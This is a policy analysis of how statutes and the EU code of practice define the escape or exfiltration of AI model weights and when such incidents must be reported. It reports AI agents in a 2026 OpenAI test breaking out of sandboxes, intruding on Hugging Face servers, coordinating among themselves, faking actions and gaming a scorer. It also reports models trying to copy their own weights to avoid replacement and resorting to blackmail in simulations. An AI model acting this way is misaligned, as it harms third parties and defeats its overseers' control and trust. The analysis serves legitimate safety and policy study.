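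As far as anyone knows, nobody broke into Meta's systems, so the leak wasn't a hack. It wasn't plainly an accident either, because Meta meant to give the weights to researchers and whoever posted the link meant to share them. "Misappropriation" fits best if the poster was an approved researcher who broke the license. If the poster lied on the application to get the files, "theft" or "unauthorized access" might fit better. "Inadvertent release" is a stretch, because Meta deliberately released the weights to researchers and had no part in the later leak. Some people would call it an escape, since the weights reached the public against Meta's wishes. The broad view doesn't require choosing among these terms, which is probably its greatest attraction.

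The leak also shows that a developer's permission can be deliberate but limited. Meta had decided that some outsiders could have copies, so the weights first left its servers with permission. Meta lost control when someone shared them outside the approved group, and a rule that covered only the first transfer would not apply to that later sharing.

In January 2024, a user uploaded an unfamiliar 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of one of Mistral's older models. This was a fairly clear misappropriation, though the employee worked for neither Mistral nor an attacker.

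Microsoft's release of WizardLM-2, a family of language models, is a better example of a mistake. A team of its researchers published the weights in April 2024 and soon withdrew them, saying it had accidentally skipped toxicity testing, which was required before release. Other people had already downloaded the weights and kept sharing them. The researchers had meant to publish the model, but only after it passed the test. A prosecutor could therefore call the release inadvertent, while a defense lawyer could argue that the team published the weights deliberately.

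In 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice, a model that generates speech. It soon disabled the project's public code repository because people had used the model in ways the company hadn't intended, but users had already made copies. Microsoft regretted the result, but it had released the model deliberately, and the copies people had downloaded were lawful. If regret were enough to make a release count as an escape, a developer could turn an open-weight release into one by changing its mind.

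A leak can matter much less when the developer is about to publish the weights anyway. In July 2024 a copy of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model appeared online about a day before Meta published the same weights itself. Under a strict version of the broad view, that copy had escaped because it was outside Meta's control.

### Over-reporting

Because of cases like the early Llama 3.1 copy, critics say that a broad list would send regulators too many trivial reports. Under the April 2024 version of SB 1047, for example, the developer of a model without an exemption would have had to report a contractor who opened the wrong folder, even if the contractor closed it and copied nothing. A regulator with hundreds of such reports might miss a serious one.

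Lawmakers responded with the risk condition. Gluck finds in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, that New York's qualifiers "raise the bar for a reportable incident". These qualifiers would probably exclude the contractor and the one-day leak, since neither is much evidence of a coming catastrophe.

But the condition also narrows what the list covers. Supporters of the broad view want a developer to report as soon as it loses control, but the condition requires it to decide first whether the loss is demonstrable evidence of increased risk. Evidence may be scarce at that point, because people who download a leaked model don't announce what they plan to do with it. Two companies with identical leaks could honestly reach different conclusions. One could argue that the public release of a sufficiently dangerous model is itself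 demonstrable evidence of increased risk, a reading the New York text neither rules out nor confirms.

California's original approach limited which models the rule covered instead of which incidents. This lets a developer find out before any incident whether its model is dangerous enough for the rule to apply, so it has one less thing to decide in the 72 hours after a leak. The Assembly committee had good reason to reject an exemption that developers claimed before training. A test of the finished model would avoid that problem, but it would not cover weights that leaked during training.

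### Open-weight developers

The list is also unclear about what it requires of a developer that publishes its weights. Most of its terms, such as theft, no longer make sense when anyone may download the weights. "Malicious use" still does, but the developer can't control what strangers do with their copies.

The final version of SB 1047 handled published weights reasonably well. It counted even an unmodified copy as a "derivative" of the model, but it would have required developers to report only incidents that affected the original or derivatives they controlled. Misuse of a copy on a stranger's computer would therefore probably not have been reportable. The reporting rule in New York's act has no such limit, so a developer that learned of a serious malicious use of its published weights might have to report it, if the use provided the required evidence of risk.

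The duty may be less burdensome than it sounds, because it begins only when the developer learns of an incident or has good reason to believe one occurred. The developer doesn't have to monitor everyone who has downloaded the model. A state might also want reports of such misuse. Those reports would be about how someone used the weights, so lawmakers could require them without listing misuse alongside theft and escape.

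### A list without a definition

The more basic objection is that the list looks complete but doesn't define anything. All six terms name kinds of events, and none specifies where the weights have to end up, how much of the file has to get there or whether a copy on a partner's machine counts. The Senate Judiciary Committee said that SB 1047 needed concrete standards so that developers would have clear direction and prosecutors could hold them to it. It was discussing other parts of the bill, but the point also applies to "escape".

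Leaving the word undefined is harder to defend in a rule that gives a company three days to report and allows penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation than in many other statutes. Legislatures often leave ordinary words for courts to interpret, and a detailed definition can become outdated or leave gaps that lawyers can exploit. But no court will interpret this word within three days, and the act as passed in June 2025 didn't authorize any agency to interpret it. A cautious developer would report everything, and a less cautious one could argue afterward that its incident didn't fit any of the six terms.

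Of the wording in these versions, the phrase "from the developer's custody" came closest to a test. With it, a developer could at least have asked whether a copy had left its custody. SB 1047 never defined custody, but its early rule on shutting models down covered machines in a person's "custody, control, or possession", including computers "remotely provided by agreement", which suggests that custody included rented servers. California has since dropped the list. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the state's 2025 law, SB 53, refers instead to unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of the weights. "Escape" is no longer among the terms.

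## The view that escape is something the model does

California's current law covers the exfiltration of weights without requiring a human to carry it out. Many alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, most fear a model copying its own weights to a machine that its developer doesn't control. A definition of escape that assumes there is a human thief would not cover this.

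They argue that developers already train models to write code, operate computers and find security flaws because customers pay for these skills, and that someone stealing weights would need much the same ones. Many models also run as agents, meaning that software lets them take many actions in a row instead of only answering questions. An agent with access to its own weights could issue the commands to copy them, just as an employee could. If such a model had picked up a goal in training that its developer didn't intend, the developer would normally retrain it or shut it down, and either would get in the way of the goal. A copy running elsewhere would be out of the developer's reach, so making one would help with almost any goal. The argument doesn't require the model to be conscious or to dislike its developer.

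Some people would reserve "escape" for cases where a model copies its own weights out, and call everything else theft or leakage. That definition is simple, but it excludes the LLaMA leak and successful theft by spies. A more moderate position is that the definition should cover both models that do this and people who steal weights.

### From Jan Leike's essay to the EU's code

Self-exfiltration is the usual name for a model copying its own weights out without permission. In a 2023 essay, *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*, Jan Leike, who then helped lead alignment research at OpenAI, argued for testing whether a model could steal its own weights and copy them to a server outside its owner's control. The essay opens with seven abilities that researchers had begun to measure, including replicating autonomously, persuading people and exploiting security flaws. A model might use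 any of those three to get its weights out. Whether a model would do this if it could is a separate question about its goals.

By July 2025 the term had reached European regulation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, and one chapter covers the most advanced models. The drafters said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet that chapter's obligations, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

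In the glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" covers "access or transfer of weights or associated assets of a model" from secure storage "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor". The term therefore applies both to a model that copies itself and to a person who steals the weights. The "and/or" also includes cases that involve both, such as an employee who helps a model get out.

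This definition is broader than most people would expect from the word "exfiltration". Access alone is enough, and the glossary doesn't explain what "associated assets" are. The word "unauthorised" also oddly describes the other actor but not the model. Read literally, the definition means that a model that moves its own files between two servers at an engineer's request has exfiltrated itself. The drafters can't have wanted reports of that, and the chapter's introduction calls for "purposive interpretation" focused on systemic risk, which should exclude routine jobs. Still, the case is no longer far-fetched, because developers are handing more of their engineering to AI agents. Adding "unauthorised" before "model" would have removed the ambiguity.

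A company that signs the code must send regulators an initial report within five days of learning that its model's involvement led to "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". It must also report if it suspects this "with reasonable likelihood". The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. The company must then update its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final version within 60 days after that.

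The five-day rule depends on the model's "involvement" in the breach, a word that fits a model copying itself better than a burglary. A model that a burglar carries off on a disk isn't involved in the crime in any ordinary sense. But the rule, through the glossary, names exfiltration by unauthorized actors, so a developer would be unwise to rely on the word "involvement" to exclude theft.

Elsewhere the drafters class self-exfiltration as an "insider threat", in the same list as disgruntled employees and industrial spies. To reduce the risk, they ask for sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines (simulated computers that keep a program away from the real one). A sandbox in the code is therefore one of the barriers between a model and its weights, and getting out of it isn't the same as taking the weights.

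The code also has a separate category called "loss of control", a phrase that some state laws use too. It means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That could happen while every copy of the weights stays where it should be, and a criminal could steal the weights of a model that people still fully control.

### Four events that share a name

News reports and online debate use the word "escape" much less precisely, for at least four different events. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* lists "escape attempts" among the results of Anthropic's safety tests in simulated scenarios. A post on the forum LessWrong, *But have the weights left the server*, begins by stating that OpenAI's AI "went rogue and escaped", although its main point is that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the weights had gone anywhere.

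| Event | What moves | Where the weights end up | Can the developer still stop the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox escape | The agent's actions | Where they were before | Yes, by shutting down the servers that run it |
| Self-exfiltration | A copy of the weights, which the model sends | Outside the controlled environment | Not the outside copy |
| Persuasion | A copy of the weights, which a person takes at the model's urging | Outside the controlled environment | Not the outside copy |
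| Unsanctioned internal copy | Perhaps a copy of the weights, within the developer's network | Inside the controlled environment | Yes, once it finds the copy |

A sandbox escape can leave the weights where they are because an agent usually runs on several computers. A commenter on *But have the weights left the server* describes a common arrangement in which an inference server holds the weights and produces the model's text, a scaffold server tracks the agent's work and passes along its instructions, and an execution server carries them out. The sandbox surrounds the execution server. An agent that breaks out can act on machines it was not supposed to reach, but each new instruction still comes from the inference server, which may be in another building.

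If the developer turns off the inference server, the agent stops, apart from any simple programs it has left running elsewhere. But another commenter points out that the software driving the agent could move to an outside machine and use stolen credentials to keep querying the model on the developer's servers. The weights would not move, but the developer would have to find and cancel the credentials to regain control.

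Persuasion is the hardest of the four to separate from ordinary theft. If a model persuades an employee to carry the weights out on a drive, a security engineer would call the employee an insider threat, an alignment researcher would blame the model, and both would be right. It may be impossible to say how much the model contributed, since an employee who has come to sympathize with a model might copy it without being asked.

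An unsanctioned internal copy, which researchers often call a rogue internal deployment, is a model running on the developer's hardware without permission and usually without monitoring. No outsider gets the weights, so this wouldn't be an escape under the broad view based on loss of control over copies. It might be one under the EU's definition, since weights can leave "their secure storage" without leaving the company.

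METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied this possibility inside four AI companies. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, METR concluded that models at all four had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments". David Rein, who tested Anthropic's defenses from the inside, found overly broad permissions, unmonitored cloud jobs and monitors that were easy to fool. But Rein found that the models were too bad at key parts of the process to do meaningful damage yet.

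### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case so far began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' models have, to see the models' full abilities. The set included 198 tasks that OpenAI had never seen a model solve, some of which may be impossible. Agents that were stuck on these tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

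The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and to start halting the tests |
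| July 20 | OpenAI connects its own agents to the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Before July 8, OpenAI's agents had also gained unintended internet access on May 26, during training, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around then. The staff who handled a related security incident in early July didn't recognize its significance.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They obtained passwords and keys, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a program that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal, and used it as a base. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part, running with reduced safeguards.

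The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. On July 19 they gained administrator access to a research cluster, a group of machines managed together, and read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. At least some of that day's activity came from a third model, also internal.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents were trying to do. The three researchers, from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They believed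 the scorer would check for cheating, but OpenAI's version didn't.

The agents also considered persuading people, though not anyone who could reach the weights. One proposed politely emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the other agents to consent or veto. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the response rejected the idea as "social engineering". The agents were more willing to persuade each other. One that had stopped to question whether an action was authorized went ahead after another agent wrote "GO".

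The victim of an attack may not be able to tell from outside where the attacking model is running. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly attributed the attack on the company to an autonomous system of AI agents. But the company couldn't say whether the model behind them was a commercial one running on its developer's servers or an open-weight one running on the attacker's. A model that had copied itself to a rented machine might have looked the same. Investigators need the developer's own records to distinguish a sandbox escape from self-exfiltration.

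### What OpenAI has disclosed about the weights

OpenAI doesn't say in its technical report whether agents copied any model's weights, but it does describe how it secured the weights afterward. By July 23 its staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models behind most of the intrusion, and the weights were "locked down". They found and shut down one more version from the same family on July 29. OpenAI also moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began replacing the encryption keys.

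OpenAI's other publications are no clearer on this point. In a July 28 update to its first disclosure, the company said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model (OpenAI, 2026). In the August summary, it referred to "quarantining" the model's weights and promised tighter control over access to weights in general. A company would take these steps to stop people from running a badly behaved model, whether or not it thought a copy had got out.

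There are good reasons to doubt that one did. Commenters on *But have the weights left the server* argue that inference servers are almost certainly separate from the machines where agents run code, and that companies guard these servers much more closely and limit the data that can leave them. The weight files are also very large, and the agents were trying to pass a test and had no obvious use for them.

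But none of this is proof. The agents controlled a research cluster and held hundreds of secrets, and OpenAI had kept copies of the weights in research locations. OpenAI hasn't said whether that cluster or those secrets gave access to the weights. Its report gives other explicit reassurances, for example that the incident didn't affect customer data, so the lack of one about the weights is noticeable. It may mean only that OpenAI thought the question too remote to mention.

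The independent investigation doesn't settle the matter either, because it didn't cover the extent of the security breach or the later activity on OpenAI's own systems. Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the agents whose transcripts they examined had faked some of the actions recorded there. The faking they saw was small in scale and was meant to deceive the scorer. Still, records of traffic leaving the inference servers would be better evidence about the weights than the agents' transcripts.

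The LessWrong post asks OpenAI to demonstrate that no copy is running elsewhere, however unlikely that seems. One commenter replied that the request was beside the point because nothing disclosed gave any reason to suspect a breach of the weights. The request seems reasonable given how far the agents got, and a short statement of what OpenAI checked would largely meet it. The public evidence shows a sandbox escape followed by a serious intrusion, but it does not show self-exfiltration.

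### Tests of self-copying

Researchers have tested separately whether models would try to copy themselves and whether they could succeed.

The best-known tests of willingness date from 2024 and involved o1, an OpenAI model. The testers gave the model a goal and stressed it heavily, with an instruction that included the line "Nothing else matters," as quoted in Zvi's *AIs Will Increasingly Attempt Shenanigans*. The model then found information that its developers were about to replace it with a model that had different goals, and it had the tools to act on this. Willison's *OpenAI o1 System Card* reports that in 2% of cases o1 tried to copy what it took to be its weights and overwrite the new model.

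The files were decoys, so no weights were at risk. The result shows that a model could try this without anyone telling it to, but its instructions strongly encouraged it. The 2% does not measure how likely a model is to do this in ordinary use.

In tests of ability, by contrast, the testers ask the model to replicate and measure how far it gets. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two open-weight models the software to act as agents and told them to make a working copy of themselves. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in 50% of trials, and a similar-sized model from Alibaba succeeded in 90%. The models already had access to their own files, so they didn't have to get past any security, which is harder than copying a file and starting a program.

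RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, breaks the problem into more realistic pieces. Its 65 tasks fall into 20 families and cover four stages: obtaining money and computing power, getting the weights out, setting up the copy on a new machine, and keeping it running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families, or in 9 when only the hardest version of each task was counted. Models could rent cloud computers and take weights from behind simple defenses, but they struggled with identity checks and with keeping a copy running reliably. In December 2025 the institute reported that the success rate of the best models on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

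These results are already out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took over outside machines and kept using them for days, which comes close to the persistence that earlier models lacked. Hundreds of agents worked together to do this against a real company's defenses. Removing a frontier model's weights from a well-guarded inference server remains untested in public. A copy would also need expensive hardware, which is harder to find or steal unnoticed than an ordinary web server.

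### Ordinary exfiltration with an unusual actor

Skeptics reply that none of this calls for a new concept, since NIST's definition of exfiltration already covers a model that sends out its own weights. The developer has to find the route, close it and change the keys, whoever was responsible. Like the theft view, a separate category for models would also require the developer to know the cause before it could name the event. Hugging Face contained an intrusion without knowing which model was behind it.

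Alignment researchers can accept all of this and still argue that the actor matters, because it affects how far the remaining copies can be trusted. If a burglar steals a model's weights, the copies serving customers are as trustworthy as before. If the model took the weights itself, every other copy has the same weights and probably the same tendencies, which gives the developer a reason to stop using the model. OpenAI took a similar step in July 2026, when it halted all training and use of its research model, although it hadn't reported that the model had copied anything.

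A model that copies itself out may also pose a different problem from stolen weights. Stolen weights do nothing until the thief runs them, and the police can arrest the thief. A model that had set itself up on a rented machine could keep acting with no one in charge of it.

Some defenses against human insiders don't work on models. The EU's code asks for background checks on employees and training in how to recognize insider threats, and neither would reveal much about a model. But a developer can run a model through thousands of invented situations to see what it does. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tested 16 leading models in simulated workplaces. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to "malicious insider behaviors", such as blackmail, when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Because the scenarios left the models so few options, the results are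 weak evidence of how often this would happen in real workplaces. But they suggest that "insider" is a fair description of a model with access to sensitive systems.

The researchers' reply is a strong reason to find out and record whether a model moved its own weights, but a weaker reason to define that event separately, since the developer can add the cause in a later report.

The skeptics' argument doesn't apply to sandbox escape. An agent that breaks into another company while its weights stay on the inference server hasn't exfiltrated the weights under any of these definitions. Lawmakers who want reports of such events need to ask for them separately and describe them by what the agent did. If "escape of the model weights" also covered these events, regulators couldn't tell from a report whether there was a copy of the weights to look for.

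## The view that only an escape that causes harm should count in law

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI under which a developer must report the loss of a model's weights only if someone dies or gets hurt. A developer whose best model was copied in full by a thief wouldn't have to tell any of the three states until the copy had injured someone. People who defend this approach may agree that the weights have escaped, but they think the law should cover only escapes that do damage.

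The first version was California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". In the text that AGORA reproduces, one kind is "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", but only if the weights belong to a frontier model and the incident "results in death or bodily injury". Injury to one person meets this condition, but no amount of financial damage does. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) calculations.

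New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act with amendments that replaced its six-term list. Gluck describes New York's and California's definitions as identical. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed two months before the bill became law in July, repeats California's wording on weights exactly.

Summaries of these laws can mislead. Gluck's paraphrase of SB 53 leaves out "exfiltration" and adds "loss of property" to a different item. Gluck also says that New York requires "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk, a phrase that seems to be left over from the bill the legislature passed in June 2025.

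### How the harm condition entered SB 53

In early July 2025, SB 53 covered any unauthorized access to the weights, whether or not it caused harm, according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 16 hearing. The committee's amendments broadened the definition by adding an item. Legislators had removed that item and narrowed three others by the time the bill passed in September.

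| Kind of incident | July 8 draft | July committee amendments | As enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of weights | Always counts | Always counts | Counts if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Loss of control of a model | Counts if it causes death, injury or property damage | Much the same | Counts if it causes death or bodily injury |
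| Model deceives its developer to get around controls | Counts outside tests for such behavior | Same | Must also show materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Model first crosses a danger threshold set by its developer | Not included | Counts | Not included |

The San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* dates the harm condition to September 5, a week before the final votes. LegiScan's record of the bill, *CA SB53* (2025), also shows amendments on September 2. A summary by the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), quotes wording that matches neither the July text nor the act, so there may have been an intermediate version of the condition.

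No one has publicly taken credit for the condition. A spokesman for state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that the late changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener had talked with the trade group TechNet, and Anthropic had given technical help, but Wiener's office wouldn't say who proposed particular edits. The outlet then asked the legislature for records and received letters to committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, according to *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

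Two other records narrow the possibilities a little. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis from September, says the bill's supporters had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns" and lists the harm condition among the changes. In CalMatters' transcript of that month's hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a witness for Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, says the final amendments came from negotiations with Newsom's administration and "stakeholders".

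In the letters quoted in the two analyses, opponents don't appear to ask explicitly for the harm condition. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wanted legislators to "eliminate vague triggers" for reporting. Another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, complained that companies would spend their time on hypothetical risks instead of "actual, demonstrable harms". The harm condition partly meets both complaints, so industry pressure most likely explains it. It is still unclear whether a company, a trade group or the governor's office supplied the wording.

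### The case for waiting until someone gets hurt

An injury is easier to recognize than "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", the test in New York's earlier bill. So two companies that suffer identical thefts should usually agree about whether to report them, at least when the cause of the injury is clear.

The condition also keeps the number of reports small by leaving out harmless cases, such as the contractor who opens the wrong folder. California's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly responds to disasters, has to review every report that a developer files. It can probably do more with a few reports of injuries than with many security alerts.

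Another argument is that requiring fewer reports would help protect trade secrets. A report about a recent theft could reveal how a company stores its weights and how the thief got in, and someone else could steal that report. The trade groups warned that criminals and foreign adversaries might target sensitive information that companies sent to the state, but they were discussing a different requirement, for regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally.

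A developer could report a theft under SB 53 in a few lines without describing its defenses, which weakens this argument. The report covers the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. SB 53 also exempts these reports from California's public records law.

Companies also worry about fines for near misses. A large developer that fails to report an incident can face a penalty of up to $1 million, and the trade groups called that excessive for "a possible paperwork error". Under the harm condition, a company that stops a theft before it causes harm has no reporting deadline, so it can't be fined for missing one.

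But regulators can learn a lot from near misses. The July analysis quotes the expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, which noted that government monitoring in other fields yields reports of "near misses" as well as injuries. US aviation regulators address the fear of punishment by waiving penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. California could similarly have required reports of thefts and waived fines for honest mistakes in those reports.

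### What "that results in" applies to

The grammar leaves some doubt about whether the harm condition, "that results in death or bodily injury", applies to access, modification and exfiltration, or only to exfiltration, which comes last. The US Supreme Court has interpreted similar lists both ways. In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), it held that the phrase "involving a minor or ward" applied only to the last of three kinds of sexual offense. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), it said that a phrase at the end of a list of parallel items normally applies to all of them.

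The choice would make a large difference to what developers have to report when nobody gets hurt:

| Event, with no death or injury | Condition applies to all three | Condition applies only to exfiltration |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder opens the files but copies nothing | No report | Report |
| An intruder alters the weights | No report | Report |
| An intruder copies the weights | No report | Report, because the intruder had unauthorized access |
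| An employee with valid access copies the weights out | No report | Probably no report |

The condition much more plausibly applies to access, modification and exfiltration than to exfiltration alone, because all three share one object, "the model weights", and the condition comes after it. The July draft had nearly the same item without the condition, and the September analysis describes the change as limiting some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

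The other reading would also produce a strange rule. An intruder who only looked at the weights would trigger a report, while an employee who gave them to a foreign government might not. And since an outside thief nearly always needs unauthorized access first, the harm condition would rarely make a difference.

"Results in" raises a separate problem of causation. Suppose criminals use a stolen model to attack a hospital's computers and a patient dies. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the similar phrase "results from" in a federal drug law ordinarily requires that the death would not have happened without the drug. State courts needn't follow that case when they interpret their own laws. If they did, a developer could argue, perhaps correctly, that the criminals would have managed the same attack with an open-weight model.

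### A theft that hurts no one for more than a year

Suppose a thief takes a complete copy of a frontier model on day 0 and the developer finds out on day 30. Nobody gets hurt until day 400, when someone uses the copy in an attack that injures several people. The developer learns about the injuries and the copy's role in them the same day.

| Rule | Does the theft alone count? | Deadline for a report |
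|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as of July 2025, 15 days | Yes | Day 45 |
| New York's bill as passed in June 2025, 72 hours | If it is demonstrable evidence of increased risk | Day 33 |
| California's law, 15 days | No | Day 415 |
| New York's law, 72 hours | No | Day 403 |
| Illinois's law, 72 hours | No | Day 403 |
| The 24-hour rule in all three laws | No | Day 401, if further deaths or serious injuries are imminent |

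For 370 days, the developer knows that an outsider has its model but doesn't have to tell any of the three states. If the harm condition applied only to exfiltration, the developer would have to report the break-in by day 45 in California and by day 33 in the other two states.

The example also shows why the harm condition is a poor definition of escape, whatever its merits as a reporting rule. The weights left the developer's control on day 0, and all that changed on day 400 was how someone used the copy.

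California's 15 days start when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident". The theft doesn't become a critical safety incident until day 400, so the 15 days don't start if the developer finds the theft on day 30. The act doesn't define discovery, so a court would have to decide whether it includes an incident that the developer should have noticed but didn't. If the developer heard about the attack on day 400 but didn't connect it with the stolen copy until day 460, it could reasonably count its 15 days from day 460.

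In the Illinois amendment, the 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. New York has the same trigger, and a second one for a developer that has determined that an incident occurred. Under either law, a company can't postpone the deadline by refusing to draw a conclusion. If it had strong evidence by day 430 that the attackers had used its model, its report would be due on day 433, even if it wasn't certain until day 460.

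But the belief must be that an incident has already occurred, so a well-founded fear on day 30 that the thief is about to hurt someone doesn't start the 72 hours. Neither standard plainly requires the developer to find out what happened to the stolen copy.

The 24-hour rule addresses that fear only in part. It requires a developer to alert the police or another suitable authority on learning that a critical safety incident creates "an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". But a theft isn't a critical safety incident until someone gets hurt, so, read literally, the rule doesn't require a developer to warn the authorities until stolen weights have caused an injury.

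This is probably an accident of drafting. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed the 24-hour rule in July, when a theft alone counted, and later amendments narrowed the definition without adjusting the rule. The committee's September analysis still uses the example of a developer that detects its model helped develop a bioweapon. That discovery alone doesn't seem to count under the final text, because nobody has used the weapon yet. A court might interpret the definition more broadly so that the rule covers more cases. A developer deciding on day 30 whether to call the police should call them, but the statute doesn't clearly require it.

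### What the rest of the definition covers

The other three kinds of incident cover some losses of weights that the first one misses, though fewer than one might hope.

One is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The definition mentions a developer's "storage" of a model, so it can probably cover a catastrophe that follows a theft from badly guarded servers.

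Purely financial damage can count only under this item, and the supervision requirement severely limits when it does. Suppose criminals steal a model and direct it themselves in a series of cyberattacks that cost banks $2 billion but injure no one. The developer would probably have nothing to report under any part of the definition.

The act's item on loss of control adds little. The act doesn't define the phrase, and its usual sense doesn't cover a stolen model that follows the thief's instructions. The phrase could also be read to cover any copy the developer can't get back, but that wouldn't lead to earlier reports, because the item also requires death or bodily injury.

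Only the item on deception can require a report before anyone suffers harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to "subvert the controls or monitoring" around it, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes tests designed to elicit such behavior. A model that disguised its network traffic while copying its own weights out would very likely qualify. A model that copied them out through a carelessly configured account without deceiving anyone might not. Theft by a person doesn't qualify. A developer could therefore have to report a missing copy within days if the model took it, but never have to report the same loss if a spy was responsible.

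It is unclear whether the July 2026 incident at OpenAI met this definition. No deaths or injuries were reported, so deception is the only likely ground. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, and that test wasn't obviously designed to elicit deception of the developer. Some agents faked actions to fool the test's automatic scorer, but the scorer may not count as part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring". OpenAI would also have had to decide whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, which brings back much of the vagueness that the harm condition removed elsewhere.

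The public may never learn how a developer answers such questions. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymized and aggregated form.

### Criticism and defense of the condition

Critics object most to waiting for harm before an escape counts. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told the San Francisco Public Press that exfiltration should be "a huge, huge red flag for authorities" because it leads to the injuries. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another of the bill's co-sponsors, warned that the theft of weights could make catastrophes possible.

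Woodside nevertheless supports SB 53, describing its transparency requirements as "evidence-generating policy" that will help lawmakers decide what to regulate later. That is a good argument for most of the law but a poor one for the harm condition, which keeps lawmakers from getting evidence about a theft until someone has been injured. Even a count of harmless thefts would help them judge how well companies protect their models.

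Defenders have mostly praised the law as a whole. Wiener called it "very light touch" at the September hearing and stressed that it protects trade secrets. In a letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, Anthropic argued that legal duties would stop competition from pushing companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. That argument also seems to favor requiring companies to report harmless thefts, because a company that volunteers such a report looks worse than a rival that keeps quiet, and a rule that applied to both would remove the disadvantage.

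Other parts of SB 53 give a company some reason not to hide a theft. Large developers must publish their practices for securing unreleased weights and then follow them. A company that knew of a theft and went on assuring the public that its weights were safe might be making a "materially false or misleading statement" about how it manages catastrophic risk. If a company promised in its published framework to report every theft, the state could penalize it for breaking that promise. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, notes that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new version of its policy.

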